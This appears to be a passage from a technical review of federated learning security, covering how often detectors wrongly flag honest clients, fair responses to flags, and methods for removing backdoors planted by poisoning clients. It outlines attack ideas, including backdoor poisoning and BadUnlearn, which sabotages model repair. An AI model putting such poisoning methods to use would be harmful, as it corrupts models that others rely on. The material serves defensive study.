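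The percentages of malicious clients used in experiments are less far-fetched for a small consortium, where a single member is a large share of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unlikely there, since the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. Those safeguards make an attack less likely, but they don't reduce the share of the group that an attacker would control if one happened. In a group of three, two malicious members would be a majority.

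In a large phone network, the most plausible way to control more than 10% of the clients is to work for the company that makes the app. Such an insider could probably also control the server and then alter the log an investigation would rely on.

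## What follows from a flag: false accusations, exclusion and repair of the model

If few clients are malicious, as estimates for phone networks suggest, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even though it rarely misjudges a client. An operator who excluded every flagged client would then remove mostly honest ones, and the attackers' earlier updates would still be in the global model.

### How often a flag is right

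Suppose a server tests 10,000 clients, of whom 1% are malicious. The test catches 97% of attackers and flags 3% of honest clients, which are roughly FLTracer's average rates. It flags 97 of the 100 attackers and 297 of the 9,900 honest clients, so only about one flag in four is correct. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, the test flags about 10 attackers and 300 honest clients, and about one flag in 32 is correct.

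Testing again helps if the errors are independent. An honest client then has a 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% chance of failing both tests. If 1% of 10,000 clients are malicious, about 9 honest clients and 94 of the 100 attackers would fail both.

When an honest client is flagged because its data are unusual, and those data stay the same, a second test repeats the error, so the errors are not independent. Suppose 200 of the honest clients are specialist clinics that always fail the test, and the others fail 1% of the time by chance. The first test still flags about 297 honest clients. A second test clears nearly all of those that failed by chance but none of the clinics. The table gives the share of flagged clients that are malicious.

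| Tests a client must fail | 1% malicious, independent errors | 0.1% malicious, independent errors | 1% malicious, 200 clinics always fail | 0.1% malicious, 200 clinics always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97% | 31% | 4% |

Adding a third test makes the result slightly worse when the clinics are included, because it misses a few more attackers and clears almost nobody. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as whether a client's updates pushed the model towards a confirmed error.

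Repeated testing harms honest clients if a single failure is enough for exclusion. With a false-positive rate of 3% per round and independent errors, half of them would fail at least once within 23 rounds, and 95% within 100.

### Honest clients at risk

Clients whose data come from a minority population risk a false flag, as do those with rare labels, faulty sensors or sudden changes in their data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups. If clients earn rewards for taking part, a wrong flag can also cost them money. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of incentive schemes that punish honest clients for not conforming.

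A client's size is a poor guide to its risk of losing influence under robust aggregation. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data split as it is across real institutions. Several robust rules gave the least influence to whichever institution's updates were furthest from the consensus. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. In the breast-cancer and skin-lesion data, the larger institutions tended to lose influence.

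Attempts to make federated learning fairer can make honest clients look more suspicious. In q-fair learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to a power $q$, so that clients on whose data the model performs poorly have more influence. With $q = 1$, a loss of 2.0 makes an update four times as long as a loss of 0.5 would. The server cannot use length alone to distinguish an update scaled up for high loss from one enlarged by an attacker.

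*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a check on direction. The server uses 20 trusted examples of each label to calculate how training on that label alone would change the model. It then checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of those changes. The method rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest updates from high-loss clients. However, the server was limited to four rejections per round, which matched the number of attackers. The method's guarantees also assume that examples with the same label follow the same distribution at every honest client, which may not hold for a hospital with a different scanner.

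### What a wrongful exclusion costs

Malkani also measured how much accuracy the model lost when the largest institution was absent, and how much more it lost when that institution attacked. The largest heart-disease hospital held 41% of the training data, and its absence lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points. The largest skin-lesion centre held 53%, and its absence lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points. With robust rules that count institutions equally, an attack by the skin-lesion centre lowered accuracy by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points.

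These figures give a rough estimate of when exclusion is worthwhile. Excluding the skin-lesion centre prevents an accuracy loss of about 3 points if the centre is attacking, but lowers accuracy by about 9 points if it is honest. Exclusion therefore raises expected accuracy only if the probability of an attack is above 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%. With rules that weight institutions by their amount of data, the attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points, so the threshold would be about 30% if losing an honest centre's data still lowered accuracy by 9 points. These attacks were untargeted. A backdoor could justify exclusion at a much lower probability, because it can do serious harm without reducing accuracy.

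Overall accuracy can also hide the effect on the excluded client. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) removed an honest client's influence from an image classifier trained by 10 or 20 clients. Accuracy on the general test images fell by at most 2 points, but accuracy on the removed client's own images fell by 5 to 15. Part of that drop was probably lost memorisation, since the model had trained on those images. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would handle new images from similar clients.

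### Malice, compromise or honest error

Even a client that contributed to the harm may have an honest operator. Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment, errors in matching labels and compromised hospital computers as sources of corrupted updates. Investigators cannot distinguish these causes using the training log, but they sometimes can by examining the client's systems.

A sensible first step would be for an auditor at the hospital to repeat the client's training, using the global model from the log, the hospital's data from that round and a clean copy of the software. If the resulting update is close to the logged one, that would suggest the problem is in the data. A very different result would suggest that something altered the software or the update, unless the hospital has changed its data since.

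| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Honest data error | The wrong labels come from one scanner, file or employee and began with a documented change | Somebody planted the error there |
| Compromised device | The device has malware, altered software or logins from an unknown account | The operator installed the malware |
| Malicious operator | Messages, payments or access records link the operator to the change | Somebody used stolen credentials |

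A mark added to many images that all have the same wrong label strongly suggests an attack, but a scanner that stamps its images could produce the same pattern. Other clients' records can help distinguish the two. If the server flagged several hospitals in the week they all installed the same scanner software, a shared fault is more likely than a coordinated attack.

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points to methods that detect suspected fake clients from internet addresses, network behaviour and social connections. These methods may show that accounts belong together, but not why their updates caused harm. The operator of a phone network can rarely examine a device, so the cause will often remain unknown.

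### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator can limit the damage before deciding who is to blame. One reasonable arrangement uses four responses of increasing severity:

| Response | What happens | Evidence needed | Protection for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-weighting | The client's updates count for less for a few rounds | One statistical flag | The weight recovers automatically |
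| Quarantine | The server stores the updates but does not apply them | Repeated flags, or a high influence score for a confirmed error | Notice of the reason and a time limit |
| Review | A person examines the log and the client's systems | The grounds for quarantine and a reliable log | A chance to submit records and an explanation |
| Exclusion | The client leaves the network | Evidence that the client contributed to the harm and that the cause remains | An appeal to somebody independent, and a way to return after fixing the cause |

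Automatic defences often reject suspicious updates outright. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) contrasts FoolsGold, which lowers a suspicious client's weight, with FABA, which removes updates far from the average. Down-weighting is mild only if it is temporary. A specialist clinic flagged in every round would keep a low weight permanently, effectively excluding it without a review. A long run of flags should therefore lead to a review.

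Exclusion does not have to imply misconduct. A hospital with a faulty scanner may need to leave until it repairs it, whatever anyone intended. Calling its operator malicious, or ending its contract for misconduct, requires outside evidence of intent.

Appeals are difficult when a flag depends on a comparison with other clients. To challenge it, the accused client would need the other clients' updates, which could expose their data, and the server's detection settings, which could help an attacker. An independent reviewer could check both on the client's behalf, but in a phone network reviewers could check only a small sample of flags. A 3% false positive rate among a billion phones would produce 30 million false flags, so most responses to flags would have to be automatic and easy to reverse.

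### Retraining without the flagged clients

Excluding a client stops its future updates but does not undo the effect of its past ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the backdoors they studied entered the global model within about 30 rounds and lasted for more than 200. The server also cannot safely return to an earlier model unless it knows when the attack began.

The simplest repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the flagged clients. Jia and colleagues did this after FLForensics traced the edge attack on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. FLForensics missed 2 of the 20 attackers, so they took part in the retraining. They may explain some of the remaining 5.6%, but a clean model might also misclassify some of the unusual images used in the attack. FLForensics flagged no honest clients here, so the result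 does not show how wrongly excluding them would affect the model.

Retraining also partly tests the accusation. If the error disappears, the removed clients as a group probably contributed to it, though some may have had no part.

The drawback is that every remaining client must repeat the whole training run. For phones, that means more computation and data transfer, and some of the original phones may no longer be available.

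### FedRecover: estimating the updates instead

FedRecover reduces the clients' work by estimating most of their new updates from the old ones:

1. The server removes the flagged clients and goes back to the initial model.
2. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients train as usual.
3. In later rounds, the server estimates each client's gradient. It takes the gradient it stored in the same round of the original training and corrects it for the difference between the recovered model and the original one.
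4. Every tenth round, all remaining clients compute their real updates. The server also asks a client for its real update whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value.
5. The clients compute their real updates in the last five rounds.

As in FLDetector, the server computes the correction by multiplying the difference between the two models by the estimated curvature. Suppose a client's stored gradient was −8 when the original model's only parameter was 1.0. If the recovered model's parameter is 0.5 and the curvature is 4, the estimated gradient is −8 + 4 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −10. Unlike FLDetector, FedRecover estimates the curvature separately for each client. Cao and colleagues found that a shared estimate could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing.

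In a test on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor with a 100% success rate. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the success rate to 1%, and both resulting models misclassified 7% of ordinary test images. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of full retraining, which is close to the most its schedule allows, since 222 of the 2,000 rounds require real updates from every client.

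The server needs to store the updates from every round, so the FLForensics log, which covers every tenth round, would not be enough. Storing the updates took up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100 TB for a million clients that train ResNet-20 and take part in 100 rounds each.

### Newer unlearning methods

Federated unlearning removes a client's influence without repeating the full training run. Newer methods start from the poisoned model or the latest round's models, so they need much less history than FedRecover.

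FedUP sets selected parameters to zero:

1. The server averages the latest models from the flagged clients and, separately, those from the others.
2. It ranks the parameters by the squared difference between the two averages, multiplied by the parameter's value in the global model.
3. In the average of the unflagged models, it sets the highest-ranked parameters to zero.
4. The remaining clients train for a few more rounds to restore the lost accuracy.

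Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP against backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20 clients, zeroing 3% to 12% of the parameters in the affected layers. The attack worked on 73% to 93% of the malicious data before the repair and 2% to 5% afterwards. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. The text describes selecting parameters with large magnitudes, but the pseudocode multiplies by the signed value, which would put large negative parameters at the bottom of the ranking. An implementation should probably use the absolute value.

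In these tests, the attackers were still attacking in the round that FedUP used for the comparison. If somebody discovers a backdoor months later, the attackers may have left, and the latest round would contain no malicious models to compare. FedUP sets a minimum number of rounds between repairs, for example ten, so that attackers can't disrupt training by repeatedly triggering repairs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose FAUN, which tries to reverse the attackers' influence:

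1. The server averages each flagged client's last ten updates.
2. Using a small set of clean data, it adjusts each average slightly to make it as harmful as possible.
3. In the first ten recovery rounds, it moves the model away from the harmful direction while the remaining clients train.
4. The remaining clients then continue normal training.

The published formula for step 3 appears to have the wrong sign. Under the paper's convention, it would move the model further in the harmful direction, so it needs checking before use.

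The tests on MNIST had 14 honest clients and 6 flagged ones. FAUN ran for 50 rounds and the other methods for 200. Two of the others, FedEraser and Crab, combine the lengths of stored updates with the directions of new ones. The backdoor's success rate was 99.8% before the repair.

| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |
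| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 seconds |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |

FedRecover took longer than retraining, probably because the server took so long to compute its estimates. FedRecover makes more sense when clients' batteries and data connections are the main constraint. Full retraining gave the best model and took less than seven minutes, so for a small model there is little reason to use anything else. FAUN's advantage should matter more for models that take weeks to train, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any that large.

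### When some attackers remain

Attackers the server missed can take part in the repair. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to half of the attackers undetected. Its results stayed close to those of retraining with the same attackers present, except under plain averaging when at least 40% were undetected. They attribute this to the attackers having few opportunities to send new updates. But the server estimates the missed attackers' updates from their old poisoned ones, so part of the original attack can return even if they send nothing new.

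An attacker can also target the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents BadUnlearn, an attack in which the remaining malicious clients send updates that pull the recovered model back towards the poisoned one. In the experiment, 20 malicious clients were removed from a group of 100, but 16 of the remaining 80 then attacked the recovery. With plain averaging, FedRecover's model still had an attack success rate of 98%, although it misclassified only 4% of ordinary images. With two forms of robust aggregation, the success rates were 2% and 3%. The 16 clients could have behaved honestly throughout the original training, in which case the training log would contain no evidence against them.

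Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, UnlearnGuard. One version accepts an estimated update only if it is about as close to the client's recent stored updates as those are to each other. Otherwise, the server requests a real update from the client. This version kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or below in their tests, but it needs the same extensive log as FedRecover.

The operator should also log the recovery rounds and test the repaired model on the target input that started the investigation. If the model still gives the wrong label, the operator can use the new log for another trace. A correct label doesn't rule out another backdoor with a different trigger.
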